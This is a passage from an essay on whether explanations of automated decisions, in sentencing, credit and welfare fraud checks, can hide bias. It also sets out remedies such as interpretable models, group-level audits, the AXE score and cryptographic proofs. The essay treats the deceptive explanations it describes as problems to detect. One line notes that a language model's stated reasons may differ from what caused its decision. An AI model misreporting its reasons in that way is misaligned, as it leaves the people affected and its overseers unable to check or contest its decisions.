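In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him, partly because he could check the answers for mistakes. But it required future reports to warn judges that:

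1. the method is secret;
2. the scores describe groups and cannot identify a particular person who will reoffend;
3. nobody has tested the program on Wisconsin's population;
4. some studies suggest that it rates too many people from minorities as high-risk;
5. its makers designed it for the prison service, and not for sentencing.

The court also said judges may not use the scores to decide whether or how long to imprison someone, and must give other reasons for the sentence.

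The warnings are honest, but it is hard to see how a judge should use them. A judge who reads that a score may be biased against Black defendants does not know whether it is wrong about the man in front of her, or by how much. Checking the answers does not help either, because Loomis could confirm that the program had his correct age but not whether it gave his age too much weight. He also complained that the program took his sex into account. The court accepted that this could make the scores more accurate, although nobody in the case could say exactly how the program did it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem.

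The duty to give other reasons is a weak safeguard too. The trial judge said he would have passed the same sentence without the scores, and he may have been right. But a judge influenced by the scores could easily say the same, because almost any criminal record contains other grounds for a long sentence. American judges had already readily accepted reasons of this kind in jury selection.

European law handles trade secrets better. The GDPR does not govern criminal sentences. But if a court had treated Loomis as the EU judges treated CK, the company would have had to show its method to an independent judge, even if Loomis still might not have seen it.

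### Which purposes can an AI explanation serve?

In *Lost in Translation* (2024), Hofit Wasserman-Rozen, Ran Gilad-Bachrach and Niva Elkin-Koren group the legal purposes of giving reasons by whom they serve. Giving reasons can help the decision-maker decide more carefully. It can give the person the decision is about something to challenge, and treat her as someone who deserves an answer. It can also serve the wider system by making institutions accountable, showing other people what the rules are, and strengthening the authority of those who decide.

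Wasserman-Rozen and colleagues conclude that the explanations AI tools generate fail the decision-maker and the decision subject but are very good at strengthening authority, which they consider dangerous. An officer who must write a letter explaining a refusal may reconsider it, but, as Peters pointed out, a post-hoc explanation does not change how a model decides. An applicant can't effectively challenge a reason that did not decide her case. She may still accept the refusal more readily because the letter reads as if someone considered her application.

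This is a strong argument against letting a lender meet its duty with whatever a post-hoc tool produces, but a weaker one against the duty itself, which falls on people. A manager who knows that the lender will have to write "district of residence" in 60 letters may ask, before the model has refused anyone, whether the lender should be using districts at all. We do not know how often managers do this. But when they do, having to give reasons can lead to a better decision, even though the model itself does not deliberate.

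Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, would allow fully automated decisions only with interpretable models, because post-hoc tools are weak. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act explicitly requires this. But complexity is no excuse under the 2025 ruling, so a lender that cannot say what principles its model actually applied seems to be breaking the law. An interpretable model would be the simplest way to comply.

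### Do people use these rights, and do they win?

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted from the start that the GDPR's right to an explanation would achieve much. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), they warned of a "transparency fallacy", the belief that people gain real power over a system by receiving information about it. Most people lack the time, money and expertise to use an explanation, just as they lack the time to read privacy notices. Individual rights are also a poor way to find harms to groups. Edwards and Veale put more hope in duties to assess and design systems properly before anyone uses them, and in organisations that can act on people's behalf.

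The number of applicants helped falls quickly with each stage. If half of the 60 applicants asked for an explanation, and half of those received one they could use, 15 would be able to contest the refusal. If a third of them did and two succeeded, 58 people would still have no loan. These proportions are invented, but a regulator who made the lender stop using districts would help all 60 at once, including those who never opened the letter.

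CK's case supports Edwards and Veale's argument. She was unusually persistent, the data protection authority took her side, and she won in court. Yet more than five years later, judges were still deciding what the company had to tell her about a contract worth €10 a month. Her case did clarify the law for everyone else in the EU, a benefit we would miss if we counted only individual victories.

Uber drivers have also had some success with the GDPR. In 2023 a Dutch appeals court ordered Uber to explain how automated systems had contributed to its decisions to close several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed these decisions, but the court thought their involvement was little more than symbolic. Later that year another court found that Uber had not fully complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties. A union and a campaign group supported the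 drivers, which fits Edwards and Veale's view that people need help from organisations.

Such requests could become harder. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse or charge for requests for personal data if people misuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A company might accuse drivers of such misuse if they want evidence for an employment dispute. Turki (2026), in netzpolitik's *Digitaler Omnibus*, reports that a European Trade Union Institute study predicts the Commission's plans will weaken workers' rights. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that national governments had agreed their position on the wider package. The package still had to go through negotiations, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the existing right remains in force for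 now.

A Finnish case is the closest to our lender's. In 2015 a company refused a man credit for an online purchase. Its scoring system gave him fewer points because of his sex, his first language (Finnish), his age and where he lived. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. In 2018 Finland's discrimination tribunal forbade the company to use this method and threatened it with a €100,000 fine. The man had complained, but it was a public official, the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated the scoring and took the case to the tribunal.

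There is better evidence that people can correct wrong data. American lenders that rely on a credit report must tell the applicant, who can then see the report and dispute it. For a 2012 study, the Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 people check their credit reports. After they disputed errors, 206 (21%) had a report corrected, and 52 (5%) moved into a better risk category. But researchers helped them find the errors, and most people who are refused credit have no such help. Correcting data would also not have helped the 60 applicants, whose addresses were right.

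Court cases are a poor guide to what usually happens, because they leave out everyone who gave up, got a useless answer or settled quietly. It is much harder to find figures on how many ordinary applicants ask for an explanation, how many explanations are accurate, and how many refusals lenders reverse as a result. Without those figures, we can't say whether a notice that names "district of residence" leads to more loans than one that gives no reason. American lenders have given reasons for refusals since the 1970s, so there are plenty of cases to study.

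## What would make explanations hard to use as cover for bias?

An applicant whose refusal letter gives "district of residence" as the reason cannot check whether that was the real reason, and the lender knows this. Some proposed remedies replace the model with one that leaves the lender little to misreport. Others test the explanations or reduce the lender's control over them. Each remedy prevents only some kinds of rationalisation, and their costs differ considerably.

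### Making the model its own explanation

The most radical proposal is to stop explaining complex models and use ones people can understand instead. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that institutions should do this whenever the stakes are high. An explanation that matched a complex model perfectly could replace it. Any simplified model that a lender offers as an explanation of a complex one must therefore be wrong somewhere, and an applicant cannot tell whether it is wrong about her.

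This argument works against surrogates but not against every post-hoc explanation. Bob, for example, told Alice the truth about her own case without reproducing his whole model. Rudin separately objects to counterfactuals because the smallest change that would reverse a decision can differ from person to person. Owing $1,000 less might be easy for one applicant and out of reach for another.

Rudin's main example is a rival to COMPAS. A computer found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida:

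1. Predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20.
2. Predict one for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences.
3. Predict one for anyone with more than three prior offences.
4. Otherwise predict no arrest.

On those data the rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error in a defendant's COMPAS form is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%. With the short rules, a defendant can check everything in a minute. He can also see that the first rule counts his sex against him, whereas Eric Loomis could never establish in any detail how COMPAS used his. If he thinks this is unfair, he knows what to object to. But he can't tell from the rules whether the arrest records behind them are biased.

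The computer found the rules by looking for the list that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the list gains a rule only if that rule corrects at least 1% of cases. This keeps the list short, but the cost can fall on small groups. An exception for people who missed payments while in hospital might correct eight mistakes in 1,000, and the computer would leave it out. Anyone could read the resulting model, but they would have to know about those eight people to notice what was missing.

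### What readable models cost

Rudin argues that complex models are often not significantly more accurate than simpler ones when the data are structured, with meaningful features such as income and age, though many people assume the difference is large. Recent comparisons mostly support her. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability for data in tables.

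*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports the AUC of models on 24 real datasets, on subjects such as credit risk and health. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case, such as a borrower who defaults, above a random negative one. The table compares the best opaque model with two readable kinds. An explainable boosting machine adds up a separate contribution from each feature and from some pairs of features, while RuleFit uses a list of weighted rules.

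| | AUC | Parts to read |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (opaque) | 0.909 | 3,051 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.908 | 2,278 |
| RuleFit | 0.900 | 133 |

The boosting machine is almost as good as the opaque model, while RuleFit ranks about one more pair in 100 wrongly. So how much accuracy is lost depends on how readable the model has to be. An applicant could follow, feature by feature, how the boosting machine reached her own score, but few people would read all 2,278 entries to find out how it treats everyone else.

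A model described as "interpretable" can also reveal rather little about how it decides. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) reports models whose accuracy on 55 datasets was within 0.12 percentage points of a closely matched opaque version, or about one applicant in 1,000. The best opaque version was about half a percentage point more accurate. The interpretable models decide by weighting past cases, and the weights are visible. But a neural network determines which cases are similar, so an applicant might learn which past borrowers counted against her without learning why the model treated her as similar to them.

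Readable models also take more work. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. In classification tasks, such as deciding whether to approve a loan, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics gave little guidance about which to choose. A lender would therefore have to try several methods, and those that search for very simple models took much longer to train. Rudin concedes that many organisations have nobody with the right training.

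People who can understand a model can find mistakes in its data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, where the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The team gained more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again. Comparisons of algorithms on fixed datasets don't measure this benefit.

All these comparisons use tabular data, so they provide little evidence about scans or free text, where complex models have had larger advantages. Rudin writes that she has not yet found a high-stakes problem that needs a fully opaque model, but she is describing her own experience. London's argument for accuracy still applies to a hospital whose opaque model finds five more cancers.

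Credit is a much easier case, and Rudin suggests two laws that would cover it. One would ban an opaque model wherever an interpretable one performs equally well. A lender could evade a strict version by pointing to a lead as small as LightGBM's, so the law would need to define how large a difference counts. The weaker law would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. This would take little more than the time to build them, and it would show a regulator how much accuracy the opaque model adds. Companies that sell secret models would resist either law, because customers will not keep paying for each prediction once they can read the rules.

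### Amsterdam's readable welfare model

Amsterdam tried something close to what Rudin recommends with Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications the city should investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes it as an explainable boosting machine with 15 features, none of which was gender, nationality or another characteristic protected by discrimination law. The features included an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

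Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on earlier applications and had staff re-examine the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The figures for Dutch citizens and others were these:

| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
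| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged Dutch citizens by the last measure and everyone else by the others. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Applicants with a non-Western nationality fared worst by this measure and were nearly twice as likely as Western applicants to be wrongly flagged.

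The city then reweighted the training data. For non-Western applicants, it gave less weight to past cases that had deserved investigation and more weight to those that had not. It did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared. But the model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap grew. The city had never compared applicants with and without children, so it missed this, and journalists found it later.

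In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than others. It also sent more people for investigation than the caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at picking the right ones. The city ended the pilot that November, after spending roughly €500,000 plus €35,000 on consultants. It went back to using its caseworkers, whom it had also measured as biased against women and Dutch citizens.

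Some of the reversal may have been chance. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. It would then have wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 15% of the time. If it wrongly flagged 30% of the men, chance would be a poor explanation. Either way, the city could no longer say with confidence that the model did not discriminate.

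The model's readability did help. Journalists could invent an applicant and see how the model calculated her score. An advisory council that included benefit recipients persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, although the council opposed the whole project. Nobody could falsely claim that the model used nationality, or hide it if it did.

But the model's 15 features looked reasonable, and people discovered the bias only by counting who was wrongly flagged. Even with several versions of the model, Lighthouse Reports struggled to explain why the bias had changed direction. It could better explain why there were too many investigations, but it did so using the training data rather than the model's structure. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of ordinary applicants, so the threshold for flagging people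 was probably too low.

The city's public description of Smart Check is out of date. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but still contains the claims that it treats groups more equally than the old process on almost all sensitive characteristics and that it selects cases better than staff do. Someone who read only this entry would think the system was fair, transparent and effective, and would not know why the city had dropped it.

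### Fidelity, group by group

A lender that keeps its complex model can at least check the fidelity of its explanations separately for each group. Its income rule has an overall fidelity of 94%, but the figure is 100% in group A and 70% in group B. Anyone who saw the separate figures would ask why fidelity was lower in B. The check takes almost no work if the lender knows which group each applicant belongs to.

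But a surrogate can pass this check and still mislead. For example, another surrogate might decline 80 people in A whom the model approved and approve 20 in B whom the model declined.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 90% | 90% |
| Approval rate, actual model | 75% | 45% |
| Approval rate, surrogate | 65% | 55% |

The surrogate is equally faithful to the model for both groups, but it reduces the gap in their approval rates from 30 points to 10. A regulator should therefore ask for each group's approval rate under both the model and the surrogate.

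A harder problem is a surrogate that matches every decision but gives the wrong reason. Suppose the 60 people whom the lender declined because of their districts are also the only qualified applicants with short credit histories. The rule "approve everyone who meets the income standard, unless their credit history is short" then has a fidelity of 100% in both groups, although it never mentions districts. To expose it, someone would have to submit paired applications that differ only in the district.

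The same mistake can make a model look worse than it is. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that used race, among other factors, to imitate COMPAS, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may have used only factors correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. She would call such imitations "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations. That would be more honest, and a lender that had to title its letter "a summary of our decisions" would find it harder to pass off the income rule as the reason for a refusal.

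*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* proposes comparing the explanations themselves. People who are alike in everything relevant to the decision should receive the same explanations whatever their group:

P(explanation | relevant facts, A) = P(explanation | relevant facts, B)

This test would catch a lender that blamed debt more heavily when the applicant was in group B. But the income rule passes, because everyone gets the same explanation, including the 60 people for whom it is false. The test is useful only with a check that the explanations are true.

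### Scoring an explanation against the model

Dishonest lenders can also fool the explanation method. LIME and SHAP query a model on altered cases, many of which are unlikely combinations, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of credit history. A lender can keep deciding real applications by gender but add a component that detects these unlikely cases and decides them by income, so that the explanation gives income as the reason.

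Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, offer a way to catch this. A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions but may work differently inside. They argue that a good score for explanations should let explanations vary from person to person and favour different explanations for models that work differently. It should also not depend on how a model behaves on cases that never occur, because the deception happens there.

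Their score, AXE, works like this:

1. Take the features that the explanation ranks highest for one person.
2. Find the real people who are most similar to her on those features alone.
3. Guess the model's decision about her from its decisions about them.
4. Repeat for everyone, and count the share of correct guesses.

If the explanation for one of the 60 applicants is her income, her nearest neighbours are people with similar incomes. Most of them got loans, so the guess that she did too is wrong. If the explanation is her district, her neighbours were all declined, and the guess that she was declined is right.

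Rawal and colleagues tested the AXE score on ten models rigged to fool LIME or SHAP. In all ten, race or gender determined the output for real cases. AXE scored the true explanation higher than the decoy every time. In one test on German credit data, the explanation that named gender scored 1.00 and the decoy 0.68. Two older scores, which measure how changing a feature affects the output, failed on three and seven of the models respectively.

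This is a good result against a known trick, but AXE has weaknesses. If the lender explained every decision by income, AXE would give those explanations about 94%, so an auditor would need to break this score down by group too. More fundamentally, AXE scores features highly if they predict the model's decisions, whether or not the model uses them. In the example with short credit histories, it would rate credit history as highly as district. The older scores might do better there, because they change one feature at a time, which can separate two features that always go together in real life. A careful auditor would use both kinds of score. AXE also applies only to feature-importance explanations of data in tables, so it cannot assess a refusal letter that a language model wrote.

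### Proving where an explanation came from

Cryptography can deal with a simpler fraud, in which a lender uses one model to make decisions and another to explain them. The lender first publishes a commitment, a string of characters computed from its model. If it later changes the model, the commitment no longer matches. With every refusal, it sends a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone confirm, without seeing the model, that the model it committed to produced the decision and that the agreed method produced the explanation. Chhavi Yadav and colleagues developed a version for LIME in 2025.

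A lender bound in this way could not secretly remove "district" from an explanation. It also could not use trade secrets, the usual excuse, to refuse to be checked, because the proof does not reveal them. The main drawback is that producing a proof takes far more computation than running the model, and the amount grows with the model's size.

The proof guarantees only that the lender did the calculation it promised to do. It does not show that the applicant's data were right. If the lender has rigged its model to fool LIME, its explanation will contain the decoy and the proof will still be valid. People also still have to decide whether the lender's rule is just, because a lender that openly penalised districts could send all 60 applicants valid proofs that it had done so.

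### Letting outsiders test the system

Most of these checks are of little use if the lender runs them itself and publishes only the results it likes. The discovery about parents in Amsterdam depended on outsiders who could choose their own questions.

Privacy law prevented the city from giving journalists the applicants' records, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. These covered eight ways of dividing the applicants, at three stages of the project, before and after the reweighting. Lighthouse Reports thinks this arrangement could become a template for other public systems. The city was unusually open. In other investigations, Lighthouse Reports had fought for more than a year to get similar material, and Rotterdam said it had never run the code designed to check its welfare model for bias.

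The arrangement took eight months and required some trust, because the city could have invented the numbers, though the journalists saw no sign that it had. When the city re-ran some of its analyses, it could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. The totals also limited what anyone could check afterwards. Separate figures for women and for migrants cannot show whether the reweighted model was unfair to migrant women. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that it might still be, even if it was fair to migrants as a whole.

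An auditor who could run her own code on the records, in a secure room at the city's offices, would not have to trust the city's calculations. She could also follow up one result with another test the same afternoon. This would cost more, and someone would have to vet her, but that seems reasonable for a system that can send investigators to people's homes. A private lender has less reason than a city to give her this access, so the law would probably have to require it.

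### Fixing the explanation before anyone complains

Explanation methods can give different answers each time they run, so anyone who wants a convenient answer can rerun the method to look for one. Suppose the district comes first in 60% of runs. A lender that runs the method five times has a 1 − 0.6^5, or 92%, chance of getting at least one list with something else at the top. It can then send that list, which accurately reports the result of one run.

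The lender loses this opportunity if it has to settle everything in advance, including the method, its settings, the random sample and the criterion for choosing among counterfactuals. It should also store each explanation with the decision, before the applicant complains. Bob could not then have switched to a criterion that let him avoid mentioning gender. Keeping these records would cost little, and a cryptographic seal could prove that the lender had not altered them.

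Committing in advance works only if the commitments are precise and someone compares them with what happened. Amsterdam did this well. Before the pilot, it decided that Smart Check had to be unbiased and outperform caseworkers. When the model failed both tests, the official in charge said he would have found it very hard to justify going on. Without those targets, someone could have defended the pilot by pointing to whichever group had done better.

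A lender that commits to an explanation method in advance can still conceal its bias, because it could choose a method that rarely mentions districts. Institutions also need to be able to correct a faulty method. They can publish a new version with a date and a reason for the change, and keep the old explanations on file.

### Justifying the rule and showing the record

In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) argue that people subject to AI decisions need normative explanations, or justifications, as well as descriptions of how a system works. They want justifications to state the institution's values, present more than one side, invite challenge, and suit the reader's relationship to the institution.

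Their example is a system that Austria's employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work. One of their sample sheets gives arguments for and against the claim that a wrong rating could harm people. Most refusal letters, by contrast, present a decision as settled. A jobseeker who reads the opposing argument already has something to build on if she wants to appeal.

Kolářová and Schmude argue for a position and propose some designs, but they don't test whether the designs help people contest decisions more successfully. They warn that an institution can tune a justification to satisfy its readers while its system discriminates, and that people tend to accept arguments that confirm what they already think. They cite a food donation scheme whose participants helped choose its priorities and then accepted its decisions more readily, even when the food went elsewhere.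 That is encouraging if the scheme was fair, but a lender might use the same effect to get people to accept unfair decisions.

They propose pairing each justification with a record that can contradict it. They take this idea from the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who argues that an explanation should state the goals of a decision and give the facts that show whether the institution followed them. Our lender's statement might read: "We mark down certain districts because more borrowers there have defaulted. Last year we declined 60 of 150 qualified applicants in group B for this reason, and none of 600 in group A." It should also include estimates of the losses the rule prevents and of what the lender would lose by using repayment records instead.

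Lenders seem unlikely to publish this voluntarily. Publishing it also wouldn't reveal the managers' motives, though the public could judge the rule without knowing them. Kolářová and Schmude insist that governing institutions must judge whether a system is legitimate, and that applicants need an easy way to trigger a review.

### Matching remedies to rationalisations

An institution can mislead people in several of the ways below at once, so a regulator would usually need more than one remedy. The last row covers the loan officers, prosecutors and language models whose stated reasons may differ from what caused their decisions.

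| How an explanation covers for bias | Remedies that help | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It misstates or oversimplifies how the system decides | A published readable model; fidelity and approval rates by group; AXE; a cryptographic proof; outside access | The institution truthfully states an unjust rule |
| It is true, but someone chose it over a less flattering one | A method and selection criterion fixed in advance; stored explanations; outside access | The fixed criterion itself favours flattering answers |
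| Honest methods disagree, and one answer looks fair | A readable model; AXE together with tests that change one feature | Two features go together so closely that the scores cannot separate them |
| It cites a respectable factor and omits that the factor is a proxy | Results by group; a justification with a record; outside access | Nobody has counted the group that the rule harms |
| It gives a sincere reason that did not decide the case | Criteria fixed before seeing the candidate; paired applications; comparison across many decisions | The real reason for a single decision stays unknown |
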